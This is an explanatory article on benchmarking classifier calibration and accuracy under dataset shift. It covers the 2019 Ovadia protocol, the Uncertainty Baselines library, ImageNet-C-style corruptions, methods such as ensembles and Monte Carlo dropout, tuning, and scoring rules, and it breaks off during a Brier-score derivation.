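# Evaluating predictive uncertainty under dataset shift: the Uncertainty Baselines protocol, calibration and accuracy

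## What the benchmark measures and where it comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers also attach a probability to each answer. Evaluating predictive uncertainty under dataset shift means checking whether those probabilities still match how often the classifier is right when its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

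Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 sharp photographs right and gives its answers an average probability of 0.96. On blurred copies of the same photographs, it gets only 60 right, but the average probability falls only to 0.85. Someone relying on those probabilities would expect about 15 mistakes, but the classifier makes 40.

Those numbers are invented, but published experiments show the same pattern. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied sixteen kinds of damage, including Gaussian blur, to test images. Across the whole set, as the damage grew, accuracy fell and the predicted probabilities matched it less closely. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, slanted images sideways in small steps and saw how this mismatch arises. As the slant increased, the networks' probabilities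 spread over more classes, but not fast enough to keep up with the falling accuracy.

An image classifier's confidence often differs from its accuracy even before the images are corrupted. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% for a ten-class classifier on 1,000 ordinary images. General-purpose models can have the same problem. In *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V and versions of Gemini and Claude, all now old models, answered questions about noisy, blurred and compressed images and stated how confident they were. They gave the overwhelming majority of answers with high confidence, but their accuracy did not track their stated confidence.

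A model's confidence matters when someone uses it to decide what to do next. The tutorial *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, describes screening for diabetic eye disease in which the clinic accepts the model's prediction if its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a human. A wrong prediction on a bad scan does no harm if its confidence is low, because a doctor reviews the case, but if its confidence is 0.97, the clinic accepts it without review.

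### Confidence, calibration and shift

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers at all. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $k$ is the number of classes. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and bird give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The list of probabilities for one input is the predictive distribution. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, so in this example it predicts "cat" with confidence 0.84.

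Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The answer is still "cat", but the confidence has dropped by about 0.2. Halving the logits on every other input would leave those answers unchanged too, so accuracy would stay the same. Because confidence can change without affecting accuracy, a benchmark has to measure both.

Calibration is the agreement between them. Tomani and colleagues write perfect calibration as

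$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: collect all the predictions made with confidence 0.8, and 80% of them should be right. Tran and colleagues use a weather forecaster as their example. If it rains on fewer than 80% of the days that had an 80% forecast, the forecaster is overconfident; if it rains on more of them, underconfident.

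Calibration concerns the level of a model's confidence, not how well that confidence distinguishes one case from another. A forecaster who knows only that 30% of cases are positive, and so answers "0.3" every time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which cases are positive. A badly calibrated model's confidence can still help identify its wrong answers. On blurred ImageNet photographs in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83 or 84% of the time.

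Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The training data come from a joint distribution $p^*(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and the later data come from a different distribution $q(x, y)$. Ovadia and colleagues tested two of the many kinds of shift this definition covers.

One is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. The correct answer is still one of the classes the model was trained on. For example, a blurred photo of a cat still has the label "cat". Accuracy and calibration can both still be measured because there is a correct label to check against.

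The other is an input that belongs to none of the model's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model trained only on animals and vehicles. A standard softmax classifier cannot output "none of these" because its probabilities must add up to one over its known classes. The best it can do is spread them thinly across those classes. Accuracy and calibration cannot be measured without a correct label, so an evaluator can look only at how high the confidence is and how evenly the probabilities are spread.

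The line between the two is clear in the definitions but less clear in practice. Tomani and colleagues treat shift as a gradual drift that begins at the training distribution and ends with inputs the model should not classify. Enough blur, for example, makes a photograph of a cat unrecognizable. Other shifts fit neither category. Tran and colleagues list label shift, in which the classes become more or less common while the examples within each class look the same as before.

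### The protocol and its three questions

The protocol trains each method on clean data and tunes it on held-out data of the same kind. It then freezes the model, so the model cannot adapt to the test data, and runs it on a clean test set, on increasingly corrupted versions of that set, and on a far-domain test set, whose inputs come from a different dataset and belong to none of the known classes. It reports accuracy and calibration separately at every level of corruption, and confidence and spread for the far-domain inputs.

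Freezing the model makes the test realistic because conditions change after deployment, when labels for the new data usually haven't arrived. Ovadia and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled examples from the new conditions could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and correct for it. They argue that testing uncertainty is most meaningful under shift, partly because simple corrections already give good calibration on clean data but can fail after even a mild change.

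Researchers expect heavy corruption to reduce a model's accuracy, but they hope its confidence will fall to match. If accuracy drops from 95% to 50% and confidence drops with it to the same level, the model is still well calibrated, and its users can see that something has gone wrong. A single score combining accuracy and calibration could obscure this, or the opposite case of a model that stays fairly accurate but badly overstates its confidence.

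The most accurate method under dataset shift is not always the best calibrated. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, a recent medical imaging paper, compares several methods on microscope images with four kinds of corruption. Under blur, the most accurate method was a variant of evidential deep learning (a technique in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class), with a mean accuracy of 0.989. The best calibrated was Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made while random units of one network are switched off. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007. Blur barely hurt any of the methods, but under noise the best mean accuracy was only 0.526, so a model's behaviour under one kind of corruption is a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

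Ovadia and colleagues set out to answer three questions:

- How far can one trust the uncertainty estimates of different methods under dataset shift?
- Does good calibration on clean data carry over to shifted data?
- How do uncertainty and accuracy change together under shift, and do any methods do well consistently?

They examined these questions by testing seven methods on image, text and advertising data. They excluded methods that use a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data, and methods that also model the inputs, because they wanted to compare methods that shared the same assumptions and differed only in how they quantified uncertainty. They found that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse with shift, that good calibration on unshifted data usually did not carry over to shifted data, and that deep ensembles (several networks trained separately from different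 random starts, with their probabilities averaged) did best on most measures.

### From one study to a library

The protocol and these findings come from the 2019 paper. They are easy to misattribute because a 2021 paper covers much of the same material, and five people, including Zachary Nado, co-wrote both.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had already created the image corruptions, and Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tested deep ensembles on inputs from unfamiliar datasets in 2017. Ovadia and colleagues added the missing large comparison, which tested many methods on the same increasing shifts. They released their trained models and predictions with the code. GitVerse's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* page, a mirror of that code's documentation, describes files holding the predicted probabilities from five independently trained models for each method on the smaller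 image datasets. Anyone with a new way of scoring calibration can therefore apply it to the 2019 predictions without training a network.

In the second paper, *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) present a software library they built to replace earlier benchmarks. They observed that those benchmarks, including the 2019 one, were in practice unmaintained because their creators had cared more about the experimental results than the code. In the post announcing the library, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Nado and Tran (2021) call it a successor that merges three projects: the 2019 benchmark, the Bayesian deep learning benchmarks from a group at Oxford, and the baselines from Edward2, a probabilistic programming library. The Oxford group has since stopped updating its code, and on its GitHub page, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, it directs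 users to the new library for its eye-disease task.

In Uncertainty Baselines, a baseline is one method set up and tuned on one task, ready for researchers to run and compare against. The 2021 collection had 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks, with at least 5 metrics for each task. That is fewer than half of the 171 possible pairings of method and task. For example, the paper's list has a dozen methods for ImageNet and three for a task that sorts requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants.

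Nado and colleagues deliberately avoided ranking methods in their 2021 paper. Their results section presents one of the nine tasks, plotting the accuracy and calibration error of 8 ImageNet baselines on four test sets: the ordinary one, ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNetV2 (a newly collected test set). A footnote explains that they left out the plot's legend "to avoid drawing comparisons among which specific baselines perform best", and points to the leaderboards in the code repository. The paper is therefore the wrong source to cite for a claim such as ensembles outperforming dropout.

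The library did add a fairer starting point for comparisons. Nado and Tran mention retrospective analyses in which a simple, well-tuned baseline beat more sophisticated methods, which suggests that much of the apparent progress came from comparing carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones. To avoid this, the library uses the best settings found for each baseline as that baseline's defaults. Its modules come with tests, and its results are averaged over several random seeds so that one lucky training run does not decide a ranking. Each baseline has its own script, which researchers can copy and change without breaking the others.

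Small differences in set-up can affect scores more than one would expect. In the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertainty Baselines* page, the maintainers warn that changing the number of processor cores "matters a lot" because it often changes the number of examples used in each training step. The library's standard network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, is a Wide ResNet that classifies 96.0% of the clean test set correctly, whereas Ovadia and colleagues used a much smaller 20-layer network. CIFAR-10 scores from the library's leaderboard are therefore not directly comparable with those in the 2019 tables.

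According to the paper's abstract, trained models and experiment outputs are available. But in October 2021 Nado and Tran wrote that they had fully released the tuning results and final models only for the eye-disease baselines, and that more would follow.

### The library today

OpenTrain's *Uncertainty Baselines* page, an automated summary, lists a change to the library's code on 2 February 2026. But the project has never had a stable release, and its maintainers warn that any part of the programming interface may change. Newcomers may not realise that the packaged version is old. Snyk's *uncertainty-baselines* page dates the latest one, 0.0.7, to July 2020, almost a year before the paper came out. The documentation tells users to install the current development code directly from the repository instead.

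In March 2024, a user reported on GitHub that Uncertainty Baselines failed to install because a required package was unavailable. A June 2021 request by Dustin Tran, one of the library's creators, for a discussion and eventually recommendations on how to measure calibration is also still open. The repository had 122 open issues by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. There is no official release to cite, so a researcher who wants reproducible numbers should record the exact version of the code and of every package it depends on.

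The protocol has stayed usable longer than the software because it needs only a trained model and some test sets. Researchers are also finding new uses for its measurements. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which cites the 2019 study, tests calibration and confidence scores as predictors of how much accuracy an image classifier will lose on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

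## Preparing the test sets and the competing methods

Before computing scores, an evaluator has to build the test sets, train the competing methods and choose their settings. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, because the code still runs and produces a ranking.

### The clean split

The evaluator starts with an ordinary dataset split into three parts. The network learns from the training set. The evaluator uses the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move at each training step, and does not use the test set until the end.

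CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Ovadia and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the training images for validation, while the example in the library documentation by Nado and colleagues holds out 10%, or 5,000. ImageNet is easier to get wrong because researchers use its 50,000 official "validation" images as the test set. The standard corrupted images are copies of those photographs, so anyone who tunes on the official validation set is tuning on the test set. Ovadia and colleagues instead held out 125,000 of the roughly 1.28 million training images for validation.

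Scores on the clean test set count as severity zero. They are needed to measure how much worse a method performs under shift.

### Corrupted copies of the test images

The standard corrupted test sets are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) chose 15 types of corruption in four categories, set five levels of severity for each type, and applied all 75 combinations to the ImageNet test photographs. They added one more type per category for checking models during development.

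| Category | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects that occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, zoom blur when a camera moves rapidly toward an object, and frost when ice crystals coat the lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

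Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types, including Gaussian blur from the extra set, at all five severities. That makes 80 variants of each test set, or 800,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet. Researchers who want to compare new results with the 2019 ones therefore can't use Gaussian blur during development.

Two papers that report results on the same benchmark, such as CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, may have used different images. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), the CIFAR version has 19 corruption types, while the ImageNet version has 15 plus four extras. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses 15 types at severity 5 only. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically. An average over all five severities can differ greatly from a score at the highest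 one, so any report of results should list the corruption types and severities used.

These sets are useful mainly because they isolate the effect of each type of damage. Every variant contains the same photographs with the same labels, so if accuracy falls between severity 2 and 3 of motion blur, the extra blur is the cause. The evaluator also gets a curve across severity levels for each type of damage instead of a single score.

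Severity levels are only comparable within one type, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, so "severity 3" covers both mild and serious damage. Averaging over types raises a further problem. They define a classifier's robustness to corruption as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

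Here $f$ is the classifier, $D$ is the clean data and $c$ is a corruption. The expression is the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted images, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. In practice, the benchmark weights all 15 types equally, as if snow were as common as JPEG compression. Someone who knows which corruptions to expect in their own images should look at the results for those types separately.

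CIFAR-10-C is also a poor substitute for ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. Scores may also differ somewhat between an evaluator who downloads the ImageNet-C files and one who generates the corrupted images in memory. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a downloaded "Gaussian noise" image has slight compression damage too.

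The same approach works for other kinds of data if the evaluator can control the amount of damage. Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or slid them sideways in increasing steps. Their advertising dataset had 37 million examples, each with 26 categorical features, which are codes that each stand for one of many possible values. They gave every code the same probability of being replaced with a random one and raised that probability to increase the shift. This roughly imitates how codes appear and disappear over time on a real advertising service.

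The text data had no graded corruption. The models were trained on posts from 10 of 20 internet discussion groups, and posts from the other 10 were used as shifted data. Those posts belong to none of the classes the models learned, so this is closer to a far-domain test.

### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

Researchers often use data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, to make a network more robust. If the alterations include the test corruptions, those corruptions are no longer new to the network at test time. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on their corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside their test set, such as uniform noise.

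Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this rule is too weak. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of basic alteration, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained on geometric alterations, such as shifting an image sideways, did far better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better. Geometric alterations helped because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur.

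To measure this resemblance, they fed images through a trained network before and after a transformation and recorded the average change in the network's last hidden layer. Calling that average change $f$, they defined the distance between a set of augmentations $A$ and a type of corruption as

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

which is the gap between the average corruption and the single closest augmentation. They use the closest one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types.

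They then built new test sets from corruptions that look as unlike the originals as possible. They wrote 30 new types, kept the 10 most dissimilar, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The errors of ResNet-50 networks with different training augmentations were:

| Training augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
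|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix improve on standard training by almost the same amount, 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage falls to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, while AugMix combines a broader range of transformations. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because several robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

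Mintun and colleagues measured error rates, not calibration, but their result still matters for an uncertainty benchmark because a network trained on images that resemble the corrupted test images faces little shift. The simplest precaution is to train every method with the same plain augmentation. Ovadia and colleagues used only random flips and crops for their image networks. Augmentation may also affect some methods differently. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite evidence that naively combining augmentation with ensembles can harm calibration.

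Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers developing a new augmentation use one group of corruptions for development and a visibly different group for testing. They warn that the four extra corruption types supplied with ImageNet-C look too much like the main 15 for this purpose.

### Natural shifts

Other test sets contain images that differ from the training data but have not been artificially corrupted. The best known for ImageNet are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

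ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. It is a good check on whether a model's scores hold up on new pictures of the same general kind. The shift is mild, though, and its size is fixed, so an evaluator can't use it to measure how scores change as the shift grows.

ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them, which makes it a good source of confident mistakes. But Ovadia and colleagues also used ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and many of the library's ImageNet methods are based on it. Because the photographs were selected from failures of the same architecture, these models' accuracy on ImageNet-A is not an estimate of their accuracy on difficult photographs in general.

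ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes, so it can test whether a model recognises objects without the usual photographic texture. A good score on it is weak evidence that the model will perform well on photographs taken in fog or through a dirty lens.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Evaluators commonly drop the other 800 logits before applying the softmax. This raises the probabilities of the remaining classes, so two groups that handle this step differently can get different calibration scores from the same model.

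A natural shift can also come from where a model will be used. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained models on 35,126 eye scans from the United States and tested them on 2,929 scans from India, with different patients and cameras. In a second test, they trained models only on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Both tasks resemble situations that could arise in a clinic.

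Natural shifts do not always make a task harder. Band and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. All 12 of their methods had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones. But when they removed the half of the Indian scans that the ordinary network was least sure about, its AUC on the rest fell from 92.2% to 80.1%. With reliable uncertainty estimates, removing those scans should have raised the AUC.

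With natural shifts, it is hard to know what caused a change in scores because patients, cameras and the share of severe cases may all differ at once. Band and colleagues checked whether class proportions explained the higher AUC and found that they did not, which left demographics and camera type among the possible explanations.

Mintun and colleagues cite two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about whether results on artificial corruptions predict results on natural shifts. They suggest that artificial corruptions are a good guide when they look like real ones and a poor guide otherwise, which would explain the conflict because the two studies used different datasets. They did not test this explanation on real-world images. For now it seems safest to use both, with corruptions to trace how a method's performance declines and natural shifts to check whether its ranking holds on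 real-world data.

### The seven methods, step by step

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods and mostly gave them the same underlying network on each dataset. The other six methods are modifications of the first.

The unmodified network, which they call "vanilla", is an ordinary softmax classifier and serves as the control.

Temperature scaling adds one step after training. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

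$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, without affecting accuracy. The evaluator runs the validation images through the network and picks the $T$ that gives their correct labels the highest overall probability. The method works less well under shift because the validation images are clean and $T$ stays the same for every later input, however corrupted.

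Monte Carlo dropout uses randomness inside a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, which discourages them from depending too heavily on one another. Normally the units all stay on once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout they keep switching off at random, the same image goes through the network many times, and the final answer is the average of the predicted probabilities:

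$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Here $w_s$ stands for the network's weights with the $s$-th random selection of units switched off. If three passes give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the final probability is 0.6. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a single setting, the share of units that switch off, awkwardly controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how much its predictions vary afterwards.

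A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by separately trained networks, rather than those from repeated passes through one network. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, each trained on the full training set. The networks' predictions tend to be similar on familiar images but may differ on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction.

The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities rather than their logits, which affects how confident its predictions are. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.5. The average probability is about 0.75. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax would give about 0.91.

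Stochastic variational inference (SVI) treats each weight as uncertain. An ordinary network stores one number per weight. SVI stores a mean and a standard deviation, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values. Training looks for the set of curves $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is larger when weights drawn from the curves fit the training labels well. The second term subtracts a penalty for differing from the prior $p$, which is a distribution over the weights and is chosen before training. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another.) To make a prediction, the program draws a full set of weights from the curves and runs the image through the network. It repeats this many times and averages the probabilities.

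SVI is the hardest of the seven methods to get working. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied it to only one layer in each block of the network. They also changed the activation function, carefully tuned the starting values and removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals between layers. Any difference between SVI and the other methods on CIFAR-10 could therefore come partly from these changes to the network. Their ImageNet tables have no SVI results, and they describe the method as difficult to get working on datasets of that size.

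The last two methods apply the same ideas with less computation. Last-layer dropout switches off units only just before the final layer, and last-layer SVI uses bell curves only for the final layer's weights. The rest of the network is fixed, so the program runs each image through it once and repeats only the small final step for each sample. But all the samples then share the same internal description of the image, so if blur has distorted that description, the distortion affects every sample.

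### What each method costs

Ovadia and colleagues list the computation and storage that each method needs in a table. There, $m$ is the computation or storage for the full network, $d$ is the same quantity for its last layer, and $k$ is the number of samples or networks. For temperature scaling, $v$ is the number of validation images and $n$ is the number of images to classify.

| Method | Computation per image | Storage |
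|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | $m$ | $m$ |
| Temperature scaling | $m + vm/n$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer dropout | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer SVI | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m + d$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $mk$ | $m$ |
| SVI | $mk$ | $2m$ |
| Deep ensemble | $mk$ | $mk$ |

The extra term for temperature scaling is the one-time computation of running the validation images through the model to find the temperature. It no longer applies once the model is in use.

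With 128 samples, full Monte Carlo dropout requires 128 times as much computation per image as the unmodified network. Last-layer dropout requires only 2.27 times as much if the last layer accounts for 1% of the network's computation. An ensemble of ten requires ten times as much computation and ten times the storage.

In the 2019 study, dropout used almost 13 times as much computation per test image as the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Much of that computation was probably unnecessary, since Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five samples. The ensemble's better results on these datasets did not come from using more computation at test time.

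The 2019 table uses the same formulas for training and prediction, but a dropout network usually needs only one random pass per training step. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore estimate that training with Monte Carlo dropout takes as much compute as training one ordinary network, and that variational inference takes about twice as much. An ensemble of ten needs ten full training runs. Variants such as BatchEnsemble and MIMO, in which the members share most of their weights, need less compute.

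### Tuning every method fairly

Because tuning can decide a ranking, every method in the comparison needs a similar search for good settings, with the same goal.

Validation accuracy is a poor goal for an uncertainty benchmark because it ignores confidence. Suppose two settings each produce a two-class model that is right 90% of the time, but one model's confidence is always 0.99 and the other's is always 0.9. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is about 0.47 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, ranks higher on NLL, while the two tie on accuracy.

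NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Calibration error lacks this property, so tuning for it alone could select a model as uninformative as the forecaster who always answers "0.3".

For this reason, Ovadia and colleagues chose settings by log-likelihood on the held-out clean images. They used Google Vizier, a service that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. On CIFAR-10 it searched over the learning rate, the number of images in each training step and the dropout rate. However, they did not tune the methods on ImageNet. For the advertising data, they chose the network's size and shape to suit the unmodified method and used the same network for all the others, which may have given the unmodified method a small advantage.

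Nado and colleagues describe a different procedure for the library's diabetic eye-disease task. They ran 50 trials over a wide range of settings, narrowed the range by hand around the best results, and ran 50 more. They then picked the settings with the highest validation AUC and retrained the model on the training and validation images together.

The two rounds are a sensible way to search, but AUC is a questionable goal because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. If a model halves all its probabilities, its AUC stays the same even though its calibration may be ruined. Retraining on the validation images also leaves no held-out images for fitting a temperature, so anyone who wants to include temperature scaling would have to exclude some of those images from retraining.

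Shifted images should not be used for tuning, since choosing a dropout rate because it works well on fog fits the method to the shift it will be tested on. Band and colleagues complain that studies in this area differ on this point, often without emphasising it. They tuned their own models with and without shifted validation images and found that access to these images significantly affected calibration error and how well the models' uncertainty identified cases for a doctor to review.

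Band and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune a model with shifted data. A hospital might well have a few hundred labelled scans from a new clinic, and it should use them. But a model tuned with those scans has an advantage over models tuned without them, so its results belong in a separate table. The main paper reports only models tuned without shifted data.

### Repeating runs and matching compute

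Two training runs with identical settings can give different results because each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. According to its documentation, Uncertainty Baselines reports results averaged over 10 runs. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 settings per model, then retrained each model with its best settings using six seeds.

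Some methods' results vary far more between runs than others'. The radial Bayesian neural network, a variant of variational inference that draws its random weights differently, had an accuracy of 74.2%, plus or minus 5 points, on the American scans, compared with 88.6%, plus or minus 0.7, for the ordinary network. A single lucky run could have made it look much better. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) now includes a note that the method did less well in a later benchmark than in the original experiments. The later benchmark used a slightly different version of the data, so tuning and luck may not fully explain the difference.

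Repeating an ensemble takes a lot of training, since ten repeats of a ten-network ensemble require 100 networks. Band and colleagues reduced this by training six networks and drawing six groups of three from them. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the groups share members, so their scores will vary less than those of six ensembles trained from scratch. The resulting error bars are very small and can be misleading.

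Band and colleagues also object to comparing an ensemble of one method with a single model of another, which they say often happens because computing budgets are limited. They built ensembles of every method they tested, including the Bayesian ones, so a reader can compare one dropout network with one ordinary network, or three with three.

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods on several metrics and, where possible, at matched compute, because much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes with several times as much training compute.

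Compute is hard to match across methods. Ten dropout passes and a ten-network ensemble use the same compute at prediction time, but the ensemble needs ten times as much training compute and storage. If training compute is the main constraint, a fair comparison for the ensemble is a single network given ten times the training compute, perhaps a larger network or one with a much longer search for good settings. A phone app may be limited by storage, while a hospital server may be limited by neither storage nor training compute. The evaluator has to decide which resource to hold equal and report the others. For this purpose, the library's documentation defines measures of the number of parameters, the total training time, and the processor time spent on predictions, and lists them alongside the accuracy and calibration scores.

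## Scoring accuracy and calibration separately

After running a model on the clean and corrupted test sets, the evaluator has a predictive distribution and a correct label for every input. Researchers commonly compare the two using accuracy, negative log-likelihood (NLL), the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). One model can do better than another on two of these scores and worse on the other two.

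### The four scores

Let $p_n(k)$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$ for input $n$. Let $y_n$ be the correct class, $\hat{y}_n$ the predicted class and $N$ the number of inputs. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a mistake made with confidence 0.35 lowers accuracy as much as one made with confidence 0.99.

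NLL depends only on the probability of the correct class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log p_n(y_n)$$

With natural logarithms, NLL is 0.105 when the predicted probability of the correct class is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5 and 4.605 when it is 0.01. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on very small probabilities as NLL's main drawback. On their shifted advertising data, for example, one method that trained badly had a median NLL of 7.479, while no other method's median was above 0.83. The badly trained method's Brier score was only moderately worse than the others, at 0.512 against 0.396 or less.

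The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, with the correct class counted as 1 and every other class as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\big(p_n(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_n]\big)^2$$

The Brier score for a single prediction runs from 0 to 2. Because of this limit, errors in small probabilities hardly affect it. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a forecaster always puts its probability at 1 in 100,000. The expected Brier score is then about 0.1% higher than for the correct forecast, and the expected NLL is about 46% higher. If the rare event is a serious disease, NLL is the more useful score.

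To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions in it that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Here $|B_b|$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. ECE is easy to explain because a value of 0.08 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points on average. However, it covers only the top class and doesn't reward higher accuracy.

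The documentation by Nado and colleagues defines accuracy, NLL and ECE for use across the library's datasets. It does not include the Brier score, so anyone who wants the decomposition described below has to add that score.

### Proper scoring rules

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts. For a score $\ell$ where lower is better, being proper means

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\,[\ell(q, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\,[\ell(p, Y)] \quad \text{for every } p$$

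where $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ is any other report. The two-class Brier score shows how this works. If the first class is correct with probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2$$

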